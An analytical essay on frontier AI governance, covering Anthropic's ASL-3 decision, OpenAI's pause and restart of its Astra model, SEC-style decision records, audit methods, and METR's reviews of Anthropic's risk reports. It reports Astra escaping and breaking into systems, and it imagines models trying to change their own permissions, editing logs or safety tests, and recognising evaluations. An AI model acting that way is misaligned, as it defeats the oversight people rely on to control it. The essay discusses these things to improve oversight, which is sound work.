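The policy covered this situation: if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The protections were also ready. They included classifiers that detect and block help with such weapons, a reward programme for people who find ways past the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One control required a second person to approve access to the weights.

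Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 did not need them. It also ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary protections because it could still rule out the danger for that model.

The decision therefore fell into a gap in the rules mainly because nobody could measure the threshold. Anthropic's amendment of its policy eight days before the release is harder to defend. After the change, ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access and skill. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it. There may be good reasons to exclude such insiders, because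 stopping them is very difficult. But under the restriction proposed for the AI hierarchy, Anthropic would have had to treat the amendment as part of the decision and justify it separately.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because of this kind of uncertainty. It said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected and that even a long laboratory study had not settled how much its models helped. Acting cautiously had worked inside the company, but Anthropic's own doubt was a weak argument for the rest of the industry to act. The current policy relies more on regular risk reports and safety arguments.

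### The two decisions and the hierarchy of sources

Neither company used the hierarchy of sources set out earlier, but its questions can be put to both decisions.

| Question | OpenAI and Astra | Anthropic and Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company's own rule settle? | That development should halt, but not what would end the halt | That the company should apply ASL-3 |
| Which other rule did it treat as nearest? | Its preparations for biological risk in 2025 | It needed none for the main decision |
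| Which principle decided? | Safeguards must stay ahead of the risk | Caution when tests are inconclusive |
| Did it rely on competitors' practice? | Not in its August and September posts | Not in announcing the decision |
| What was the default under uncertainty? | Pause work that did not meet the new controls | Release with stricter protections |
| Which rejected alternatives did it publish? | None in those posts | It explained why it could not keep the lower level |

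In June 2025, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, though it was not yet sure they had reached it. On 7 August 2026 it wrote that it was "applying the same principle" to Astra. The comparison is a good argument for preparing early, but it is much less useful for choosing safeguards, because the biological danger came mainly from users who might ask for help with a weapon, whereas Astra might break into systems without anyone asking. By September OpenAI had recognised this difference and was treating misuse and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate dangers.

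OpenAI has a provision that lets it relax safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, but it didn't invoke it for Astra. Its Safety Advisory Group was supposed to consider the risk from other companies' models regardless, but OpenAI did not say in its posts what the group concluded.

Those posts also do not include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, any dissent, or the findings of the government agencies and outside organisations that OpenAI planned to involve. OpenAI did not discuss whether it had considered a complete halt, a release only to people who defend computer systems, or no release at all. Outsiders can check that OpenAI slowed down, but not whether its reasons for speeding up again were sound.

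Based on public information, the August slowdown looks defensible. OpenAI had strong evidence of danger and acted without waiting for certainty, despite the substantial sacrifices involved. The restart on 28 August is harder to judge. The escape three weeks later does not prove that restarting was unreasonable, but it is unclear whether OpenAI could have known beforehand that the automatic stop would fail. A company can easily test such a stop by triggering it during a harmless run. If OpenAI had never done so for this system, its reliance on the stop would be difficult to defend. It is also unclear whether the run that escaped was the one OpenAI had restarted.

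Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 is easier to defend, because it followed a rule written in advance and placed little burden on the public. It is less clear that ASL-3 was enough, because Anthropic defined the level's requirements, had just narrowed one of them, and judged for itself whether it had met them.

### When "cannot rule out" means "yes"

Both companies acted as if a danger they could not rule out were real. The main argument for this is that leaving out safeguards that are needed could do far more harm than adding ones that are not. Suppose stricter safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent a $200 billion disaster, which OpenAI would count as severe harm. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of the disaster without them is above 1 in 2,000. No capability test can show that the chance is lower than that, so a company that waited for proof of danger would leave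 out safeguards in cases where it should have them.

The rule also removes an incentive to test badly. It requires safeguards unless the company proves the model is safe, which weak tests can't do. If safeguards were required only after proof that the model was dangerous, a company could avoid them by running weak tests.

Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. If every new model qualifies, the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from the rest. OpenAI must then decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and it published no pass mark for that decision.

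The costs also become permanent. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers, but eWeek argued that an extra 20 per cent of computing power would reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Safety measures can also make people less safe. If a filter stops a hospital's engineers from finding a flaw in their own network, an attacker may find it first. Competitors may not adopt similar measures. After OpenAI announced its August measures, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since called for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry, which would spread the cost more evenly.

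A company can also use "cannot rule out" as a reason not to investigate a risk further. Once it has applied the safeguards, it has little commercial reason to pay for a long study that might show they are unnecessary, and even less to pay for one that might show they are inadequate. It should therefore say what evidence would change its judgment in either direction and set a date to review it. Anthropic partly did this in 2025 by calling its decision provisional.

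The rule also works only if the company has already decided which safeguards to apply when it treats a danger as real. Anthropic had spent months preparing its list of protections. OpenAI had no standard ready and had to write one while an important model was on hold. Any developer could end up in OpenAI's position as its tests become less conclusive. Anthropic could still rule out the level above ASL-3 in May 2025, but a company that can't rule out the next level has to treat its model as having reached that one too. A developer should therefore write the safeguards for each level while its tests can still show that its models are below it, because otherwise the only precaution it will have ready is to stop.

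## What should a developer record, and whom should it consult, before deciding?

In its August and September posts about Astra, OpenAI did not describe the alternatives it rejected or any internal dissent. American companies provide much of this kind of information when they ask the Office of the Chief Accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a transaction that no accounting rule clearly covers. They can ask before they file their accounts.

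### How companies consult the SEC

SEC's *Guidance for Consulting with the Office of the Chief Accountant*, in its August 2008 version, encourages companies to ask about "unusual, complex, or innovative transactions" that lack clear guidance. It suggests that a company include the following in its submission:

- the facts, including the purpose of the transaction and any deadlines
- the specific question
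- the accounting treatment the company proposes, and why
- the alternatives it considered and rejected, and how each would affect its accounts now and later
- what it plans to tell investors
- the views of its audit committee, the board members who oversee financial reporting
- its auditor's conclusion, and whether the auditor has discussed the issue with its own technical experts
- any earlier SEC staff position it knows of, and any discussions with other parts of the SEC

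The company therefore has to work out its own answer before it asks the SEC for one. SEC staff search the accounting literature for anything the company missed and look for earlier cases they could follow or reason from. They may also describe the case to standard-setters or uninvolved accounting firms without identifying the company. The company can expect a conclusion in two to three weeks and can ask the chief accountant to review it. It should apply in writing and under its own name because, as the SEC still warned in 2023, it cannot rely on the answer to an anonymous or telephone inquiry.

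GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001), a review by Congress's audit agency, reports that the office received 113 written submissions in 2000, carried over 21 from the year before, and closed 116 of these 134. About 62 per cent of the new submissions came from companies and their auditors, and the rest came from SEC staff reviewing filings. The SEC received more than 14,000 filings that fiscal year, so companies were consulting only on a small number of hard cases. Company and accounting representatives estimated that bringing a case cost $25,000 to $100,000 in legal and accounting fees.

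They also complained that they often could not tell how the staff had reached a decision. The staff gave their answer and reasons orally, then wrote an internal memorandum that included the treatments they had rejected. Companies that often dealt with the SEC had learned how the process worked, while others felt they had to depend on a large accounting firm. Few companies appealed, and the representatives said no appeal had changed the result. Some companies feared that an appeal would lead the SEC to question other parts of their accounts.

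GAO did not assess whether the SEC's answers were right, so its review shows only that a regulator can run such a process. In a similar process for AI, the regulator should give its reasons in writing and publish them without identifying details, so that smaller developers could learn from earlier cases.

The SEC's process was still running in December 2025, when its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, suggested that the PCAOB consider a similar process for questions about auditing standards. In the same statement, he acknowledged that his office's staffing had "declined significantly" (SEC, 2025).

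### What makes a judgment reasonable?

In 2008 an SEC advisory committee tried to set out what a good accounting judgment involves. Companies complained that regulators overruled reasonable judgments, and regulators complained that companies defended errors by calling them judgments. The committee first proposed that the SEC adopt a "judgment framework", according to *Panel Discussion* (2008), a PCAOB briefing paper. It later asked only for a policy statement explaining how the SEC evaluates judgments. One member, Dennis Beresford, told *CFO* magazine that the framework had been "an unrealistic goal".

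*Complexity DeCIFiRed* (Moss and Smith, 2008) lists the main factors the committee wanted regulators to consider: whether a company thoroughly analysed the transaction and the relevant literature, compared alternative views and practices, documented why it chose one, and involved people with the right expertise.

Another member, Gregory Jonas, described the hardest parts in the SEC Historical Society's *Deloitte Fireside Chat* (2009). He said companies spend nearly all their effort defending the option they chose, although a critic probably prefers one they rejected. They also give reasons based on their own convenience, such as which data they had on hand, and often don't check whether those data are any good. Regulators should ask whether a judgment was reasonable given the facts available at the time, even if they would have decided differently.

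Critics feared that companies would follow the list as a formality and then claim immunity from challenge. Posner (2008), in *SEC posts Final Report of Advisory Committee on Improvements to Financial Reporting*, reports that the committee did not intend to create such a safe harbour. By October 2009 neither the SEC nor the PCAOB had formally acted on the judgment proposal, and the PCAOB was waiting for the SEC to act first. But Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, who moderated the 2009 discussion, pointed out that the factors closely matched the advice SEC staff already gave companies that consulted them.

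The third participant, Robert Kueppers of Deloitte, suggested that when the arguments on both sides are equally good, the company should perhaps win. That is reasonable when the choice is between two accounting treatments that would both inform investors, or two sets of AI safeguards that are both sufficient. But if the arguments for and against taking a dangerous step are equally good, the developer should wait, under the default in the AI hierarchy.

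### A decision record for the overnight model

A decision record is written before a decision takes effect and sets out the question, sources, alternatives, reasons and dissent. The form below adapts the SEC's list and the committee's factors to AI safety. No AI company or regulator has adopted it, and the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the overnight model |
|---|---|
| Question | May the model work unattended at night on research code for three months, and with what access? |
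| Why no standard applies | State law covers extensive internal use but does not define adequate safeguards. Our framework requires a strong argument but does not say how much evidence is enough. |
| Sources consulted | Level 1: rules protecting model weights from insiders. Level 2: our published principle that a model must not control the evidence about its own safety. Level 3: published results for monitors that review whole sessions. |
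| Rival analogies | Laboratory containment. We used it for the network barrier but not for approvals, because a pathogen cannot mislead the staff who check it. |
| Evidence and its limits | No misbehaviour in 300 trials, which leaves a failure rate of up to 1 per cent. The longest trial lasted four hours, but night sessions will last ten. We do not know how many trials the model recognised as tests. Engineers caught 17 of 20 planted flaws. |
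| Alternatives | Open internet access: rejected, because no source supports it. A short list of approved websites: rejected until we have tested the filter. Supervised daytime work: safer but slower, and our fallback. |
| Dissent | A security engineer would wait until reviewers catch at least 19 of 20 planted flaws. We did not wait, but two engineers will now read every change. |
| Who decided | The heads of research and safety, by name, with the date and everyone they consulted. |
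| What would reverse the decision | Any attempt to leave the isolated copy, any unapproved change to a safety test, a new version of the model, or a pair of reviewers missing more than 2 of the next 40 planted flaws. |
| Review date | 30 days after the start. Permission ends that day unless the same two people renew it. |

The developer changed the plan after the security engineer objected. One reviewer missed 15 per cent of the planted flaws. Two such reviewers would both miss the same flaw only about 2 per cent of the time if their mistakes were independent. They would probably do worse, because a flaw that is hard for one engineer to spot is usually hard for another. So the developer measures the pair's performance instead of relying on this calculation.

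The last two fields, the conditions for reversal and the review date, are not on the SEC's list because a company's accounts describe a period that has ended, whereas a model keeps working after the developer's decision. OpenAI already records similar conditions for reversal when it accepts a risk. The review date helps with changes that nobody foresaw. Permission ends automatically on that date, so if a manager forgets the review, the run stops.

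A developer should not write a record this long for every decision. Jonas said the committee had in mind only major, complex or highly uncertain judgments, and that applying all its factors to the thousands of smaller ones would be overkill. An AI developer could reserve the full record for steps that might cause severe harm or that it could not reverse, and use a standing rule for routine cases.

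### Why the record has to come first

Jonas noted that overseers distrust a document that appears the day before a company has to explain itself, because they cannot tell whether anyone thought the issue through at the time. The same is true of AI decisions. After a month without incident, the security engineer's warning would look excessive, and a manager might honestly forget having taken it seriously. If there had been an accident instead, the manager might remember having had doubts all along.

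Writing the record in advance can also affect the decision. Someone filling in the evidence field may notice that no trial lasted as long as a night session, while there is still time to run a longer one. The developer should lock the record when the decision takes effect and give a copy to someone outside the project. It can add dated notes later but should not change the original text.

In an emergency, people should act first. If a model has broken into another organisation's system, for example, an engineer should stop the model and write down the time, the known facts and the reason for acting. The full record can follow within a day or two, marked as written afterwards.

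### New information, a new policy or an error?

Developers will reverse some decisions, and the reason for a reversal determines what else they have to fix. The accounting standard IAS 8 treats revised estimates, changed policies and errors differently, and the same distinctions work for AI safety decisions.

Suppose that three weeks into the run, outside researchers publish a new way to escape the isolation software. The developer should stop the model and check whether anyone has used the method, but the original judgment may still have been defensible because the method was unknown at the time.

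Suppose instead that nothing has gone wrong, but the company decides that two engineers should read the changes made by every research model. This is a new policy, so the company should explain why it is better, apply it to similar models and decide whether any earlier work needs a second reading.

Suppose someone finds a log from before the decision, which nobody had read, showing that the model had repeatedly tried to change its own permissions. The developer made an error, because it failed to use reliable information it already had. It should correct the record and reopen every other decision that relied on the same tests.

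Managers will usually prefer to attribute a reversal to new information, because then nobody is blamed. Someone who did not make the original decision should therefore classify the reversal, by asking whether a reasonable effort would have uncovered the fact by the date on the record. The answer will sometimes be unclear. If the fact was in one log among 10,000 and no search tool would have picked that log out, missing it might not be an error.

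### Whom to consult

Advisers are most useful before the developer commits to a plan. Jonathan Wiggins, an SEC deputy chief accountant, advised companies to approach his office long before an audit or filing, the publication CFO reported. An AI developer should likewise ask for advice before it promises a launch date or reserves the computers for a run.

The developer should first consult an internal safety group, which knows the model and can help decide which test results would stop the project. But the group's members depend on the company for their pay and promotion, so the riskiest decisions should also go to a committee of the board. Directors can rarely judge whether a monitor works, but they can ask why management overruled an objection and refuse permission. They should see the whole record, since a summary may leave out the dissent.

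A government institute such as Britain's AISI can draw on its tests of several companies' models, much as SEC staff look for earlier cases. It might know that a similar isolation system failed elsewhere, although confidentiality could limit what it tells the developer. AISI's advice would not bind anyone, and a developer should not present it as approval.

Outside experts are most useful when asked a narrow question. According to GAO, SEC staff may summarise a case on paper, without naming the company, and ask one key question about it. A developer could describe its isolation system in the same way and ask three security specialists how they would break out of it. Anonymity offers less protection here than in accounting, because so few companies build frontier models that an expert may guess which one is asking.

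The developer should record what it asked its advisers, what it told them and how they replied. It should name every adviser, including those who disagreed, so that it cannot ask six experts and report only the two who approved. Under the SEC's guidance, a company may write down its understanding of the staff's position and send the staff the draft for comment. An AI developer could do the same with its advisers, which would prevent it from recording "we saw no obvious flaw" as "they confirmed it was safe".

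For the overnight model, consulting the internal safety group and one outside security specialist would probably be enough at first. The developer should involve the board committee if it wants to give the model direct access to working code, or if management wants to go ahead despite the safety group's objections.

### What protects dissent

OpenAI's September guidelines already call for a dissent report from someone outside the training team. But employees will leave a field for dissent empty if they think they could lose their jobs for filling it in.

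On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers who had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. They addressed it to three of the company's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

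OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly explain what they had shared or which policies they had broken.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) includes the researchers' account. Korbak said he was told that OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for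 putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also included a warning that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak freely.

These accounts do not show who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who reveals secrets, especially secrets that could help an attacker, but it may also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose findings are unwelcome. Either way, employees who cannot tell which conversations are allowed will probably say less to outside investigators.

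Developers can reduce this uncertainty beforehand. Before an outside investigation begins, the company should agree in writing what staff may share, with whom, and who will answer questions about borderline material. Dissenters should write their own entries in the decision record and be able to send them straight to the board committee. Managers may answer these entries but not edit them. If the company wants to dismiss someone who has recently objected to a safety decision or spoken to an outside investigator, people outside that person's management line should review the evidence first. The company could still dismiss someone who leaked secrets, but it would have to show its evidence to someone with less interest in the outcome.

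### Do candid records create legal exposure?

A company's lawyers may advise against keeping such records, since a vague record would give a plaintiff less to quote. If the overnight model caused serious harm, the plaintiff could use a detailed record to show a jury that reviewers had missed 3 of 20 planted flaws, that a security engineer wanted to wait, and that two named executives went ahead.

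*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces legal exposure for responsible developers. Following common practice is not a complete defence in American courts, so a developer benefits from being able to show that it took care. The paper cites research on the nuclear industry by Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, lawyers and insurers and found that good governance records can significantly reduce liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. Aviation software rules also require documentation that auditors can trace through a program's whole life. According to the paper, these requirements helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

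This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from industries with established safety rules that a court can compare a company's records against. A frontier developer often has no such rule, which is why it needs the record. The argument also applies only to developers whose decisions were reasonable. A careless company may do better in court with few records, so a voluntary system would tend to attract the companies that least need it. Even a careful company might suffer if a jury read the engineer's warning with the accident in mind.

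Without a record, test results, messages and witnesses would still exist, but the developer would find it harder to show how it had answered the warning. The most dangerous document is probably an objection with no reply. In the example, the developer answered by adding a second reviewer, and it can explain why it thought that was enough. Staff should write down facts and reasons and avoid guessing at legal conclusions, such as whether a plan is "negligent". Lawyers can review the record, but a developer should not send every safety discussion through them just to keep it confidential. American law generally protects communications with lawyers but not the facts discussed in them, and the secrecy could keep the record from outsiders who need to examine it.

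Legislators could change the incentives. Kierans and colleagues want NIST's risk framework to require transparent documentation of decisions that trade one risk against another, and they suggest that a federal body could certify companies' practices. As a model for rewarding companies that adopt strict standards, they cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for radiological accidents at the maximum insurance available to it. But they acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm, so victims or taxpayers might bear the rest of the loss.

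A complete safe harbour for companies that keep records would protect a company that filled in every field and still made a reckless decision. Critics of the 2008 committee worried about the same problem. A narrower law could require decision records for the most dangerous steps and stop plaintiffs from using the mere existence of dissent as proof of negligence, while still letting them use the facts the dissenter raised and the company's response.

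## How can an outsider audit a judgment that no standard governs?

An auditor checks a claim against criteria, such as a company's inventory figure against the accounting standard on inventory. The result is assurance, an independent examiner's stated degree of confidence that the claim meets those criteria. Suppose the developer in the overnight example gives an auditor its decision record and claims that its safeguards are adequate. The auditor can confirm that the safeguards exist, but no law or company rule sets out how much protection is enough.

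### Criteria an auditor can use

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, requires suitable criteria. An auditor who cannot find any must turn the work down, unless the law requires the work to be done. Criteria can come from a legislature or a standard-setter, but a company and its auditor can also develop their own for a single engagement, provided that readers can see them and that they have five characteristics. The table checks two criteria for the overnight model against these characteristics.

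| Characteristic | What it demands | "The safeguards must be adequate" | "An engineer must approve every change to the safety tests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Helps readers make decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Leaves out nothing likely to affect those decisions | Depends on what the auditor includes | No, it ignores other routes to harm |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach consistent results | No | Yes |
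| Neutrality | Free from bias | Depends on who defines "adequate" | Yes |
| Understandability | Readers know what it means | No | Yes |

The broad criterion fails mainly because two honest auditors could apply it and disagree. The narrow one is reliable but incomplete, so an auditor would need several like it. Some can come from the AI hierarchy, such as whether the developer looked for an applicable standard before it relied on an analogy. Financial auditors already work this way when no specific standard applies and a company has chosen its own accounting policy under IAS 8. They check how the company reached its policy and whether the result is relevant and reliable.

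ISAE 3000 also allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, such as "an engineer approved every change". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest the claim is materially wrong, so readers need to know how much work the auditor did.

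### Procedure, evidence and conclusion

An auditor can examine whether the developer followed its procedure, whether its evidence is sound, and whether its conclusion is reasonable. An accountant or lawyer could check most of the procedure, which involves dates, approvals and sources. Checking the evidence takes technical skill and access to the model. To assess the conclusion, the auditor judges whether a competent outsider could have accepted the plan on that evidence.

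A developer's record, evidence and safeguards can differ in quality. A developer might complete every field of its record but rely on 300 trials that the model recognised as tests. It might collect excellent evidence that its engineers miss half of all planted flaws, then let the model change working code anyway. Or it might choose sensible safeguards but write the record two days after the run began. A single verdict on "safety" would hide these differences, so the auditor should give a separate opinion on each of the three.

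### Methods from the audit of estimates

Accountants regularly audit figures that can only be estimated, such as how much of its lending a bank will never recover. Under ISA 540, the international standard on auditing estimates, the auditor can test the method, assumptions and data that management used. The auditor can also form an independent figure or range and compare management's estimate with it.

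ISA 540 also requires auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out. The review helps them see where management tends to go wrong, but they should not fault an estimate that was reasonable given the information available at the time.

All these methods work for the overnight model. The developer recorded that engineers caught 17 of 20 planted flaws. To test the method, the auditor would ask who planted the flaws, how subtle they were and whether the engineers knew about the exercise. The auditor could then repeat the exercise with flaws nobody at the company had seen.

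The auditor would start an independent estimate from the 3 flaws missed out of 20. With so few flaws, the true miss rate for one engineer could plausibly be from 3 to 38 per cent. For a pair of engineers, the range is about 0.1 to 38 per cent, depending on how often both miss the same flaws. That range is too wide to support any claim, so the auditor would need the results of the developer's planned pair tests.

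An auditor can compare the developer's past predictions with what happened. Suppose the developer predicted in five earlier records that at most 1 per cent of sessions would trigger an alarm, and the actual rates were between 2 and 5 per cent. One such miss could be bad luck, but five in the same direction suggest that the developer is too optimistic, and the auditor should trust its next estimate less.

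METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has already used similar methods to check a claim by Anthropic. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR recalculated one of the indicators, got 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

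METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This range doesn't directly test Anthropic's figure because it covers acceleration from every cause, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of that. But it gives readers a much better idea of the uncertainty than Anthropic's public sentence did.

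### An audit programme for one decision record

No auditor or regulator has adopted the programme below, which applies these methods to the overnight model.

1. Agree in writing on the criteria, the access and the right to publish before seeing any results.
2. Get the locked record from the person outside the project who holds it, and check that its date is earlier than the first session.
3. Search independently for rules that apply and for analogies the developer missed.
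4. Trace each important fact in the record to logs taken directly from the company's systems. Then pick other logs at random and check whether the developer recorded anything unfavourable in them.
5. Use a program to check every change to the safety tests, and read a random sample of the other changes.
6. Form a range for each important failure rate before looking at the developer's figure.
7. Repeat the tests that matter most. Plant new flaws, run a trial as long as a night session and trigger the automatic stop.
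8. Compare the developer's earlier predictions with what happened.
9. Interview the engineer who dissented, and the outside advisers, without managers present.
10. Decide whether a competent outsider could find the decision reasonable, and state what would make the opinion expire.

Step 5 treats the safety tests separately because sampling often misses rare events. If the model made 6,000 changes and the auditor read 300 without finding an unapproved one, nearly 60 of the rest could still be unapproved. One unapproved change to a safety test might be enough to hide a dangerous model.

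Financial auditors give a qualified opinion when a problem is material but confined to one area, and an adverse opinion when it undermines the accounts as a whole. When they can't get enough evidence to form an opinion, and the missing evidence could affect the whole, they disclaim. The same opinions suit a decision record:

| Finding | Opinion |
|---|---|
| The developer missed a source that would not have changed its safeguards | Unqualified, with a comment |
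| No trial lasted as long as a night session | Qualified: the failure rate applies only to shorter sessions |
| The developer recorded an adviser's doubts as approval | Qualified, or adverse if it did so deliberately |
| The model could edit its own logs | Adverse: most of the other evidence depends on them |
| Staff wrote the record after the run began and backdated it | Adverse |
| The company refused direct access to its logs | Disclaimer |

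The invented record for the overnight model would probably get a qualified opinion. The developer admitted that its longest trial lasted four hours and that it didn't know how many trials the model had recognised, but both weaknesses remain. An adverse opinion seems too harsh, because the isolated copy and the engineers' approval limit the harm even if the failure rate is wrong.

### Compliance reviews and internal audit

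The most developed proposal for auditing procedure is the compliance review, in which an outside party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which would examine whether the framework and its application reduce risk enough. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to compliance reviews by May 2025.

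Homewood and colleagues describe review options ranging from minimalist to comprehensive. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, accountants work with domain experts every 12 months to examine staff practice and technical systems. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

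For the overnight model, a minimalist reviewer could confirm that the company has a rule on engineers' approval, but not that anyone follows it. In the comprehensive version, the reviewer turns each promise into a control that someone can check. A promise of human review might become a setting that rejects any change without two named approvals, which the reviewer could test by submitting a change with only one.

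Homewood and colleagues also write that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management, but may also censor themselves. Reviewers can be a security risk too. The paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

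A compliance review, such as the Illinois audits that begin in 2028, can't find that safeguards fell short if the developer's framework never specified what was sufficient. A developer can reduce this problem by including in its framework a procedure for decisions that no standard covers. A reviewer could then check whether the developer wrote a record, consulted the sources in order and answered the dissent, even though no rule settles the decision itself.

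Internal auditors could make the same checks more often. They are employees, but they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that such a team could find ineffective risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers.

Internal auditors can see material that a company would never show an outsider, and they can look at a decision record within days. But they depend on the company for their salaries, and the public rarely sees their reports. They would be most useful alongside outside auditors, who could repeat a sample of their work and ask the board what it did about the internal auditors' findings.

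### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of October 2026 is the closest thing so far to an outside opinion on a developer's conclusion. It covered the part on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Anthropic based this argument on eight claims. One was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others were that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

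*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether the section's conclusion was right. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, without altering any conclusion.

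The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

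The difference in reasons matters because the reasons stop holding at different times. Suppose an engineer says a bridge is safe because its steel is strong, and an inspector agrees only because no heavy lorry has crossed it yet. The inspector's reason will stop holding when the first heavy lorry arrives. Similarly, a more capable model could end METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic even if Anthropic's safeguards didn't change.

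Under the audit programme above, METR's findings would support limited assurance that the risk was low in July, and that assurance would expire no later than the next large gain in capability. The findings would also support an adverse opinion on any claim that Anthropic could reliably detect a higher risk. A reader who saw only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss the adverse opinion, which matters more for future models.

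METR has published a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had both redacted and unredacted drafts of the first of these reports. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

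METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. The reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In both of its reviews of the August report, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but disagreed with an important part of the argument for it.

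### Evaluators inside the companies

By the time of the October review, a METR team was also working inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. It explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the private evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

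Anthropic can't veto what METR's team publishes, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but the company can require redactions. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader publication rights than it gives its other evaluators.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ in ways that affect what the public learns:

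| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but can require redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

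The team inside Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks studying how fast the company was improving its models. It held about fifteen interviews and used internal data. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

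METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is a valuable protection because readers know what they can't check, but METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could help write standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra thinks companies' current claims are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing new evidence.

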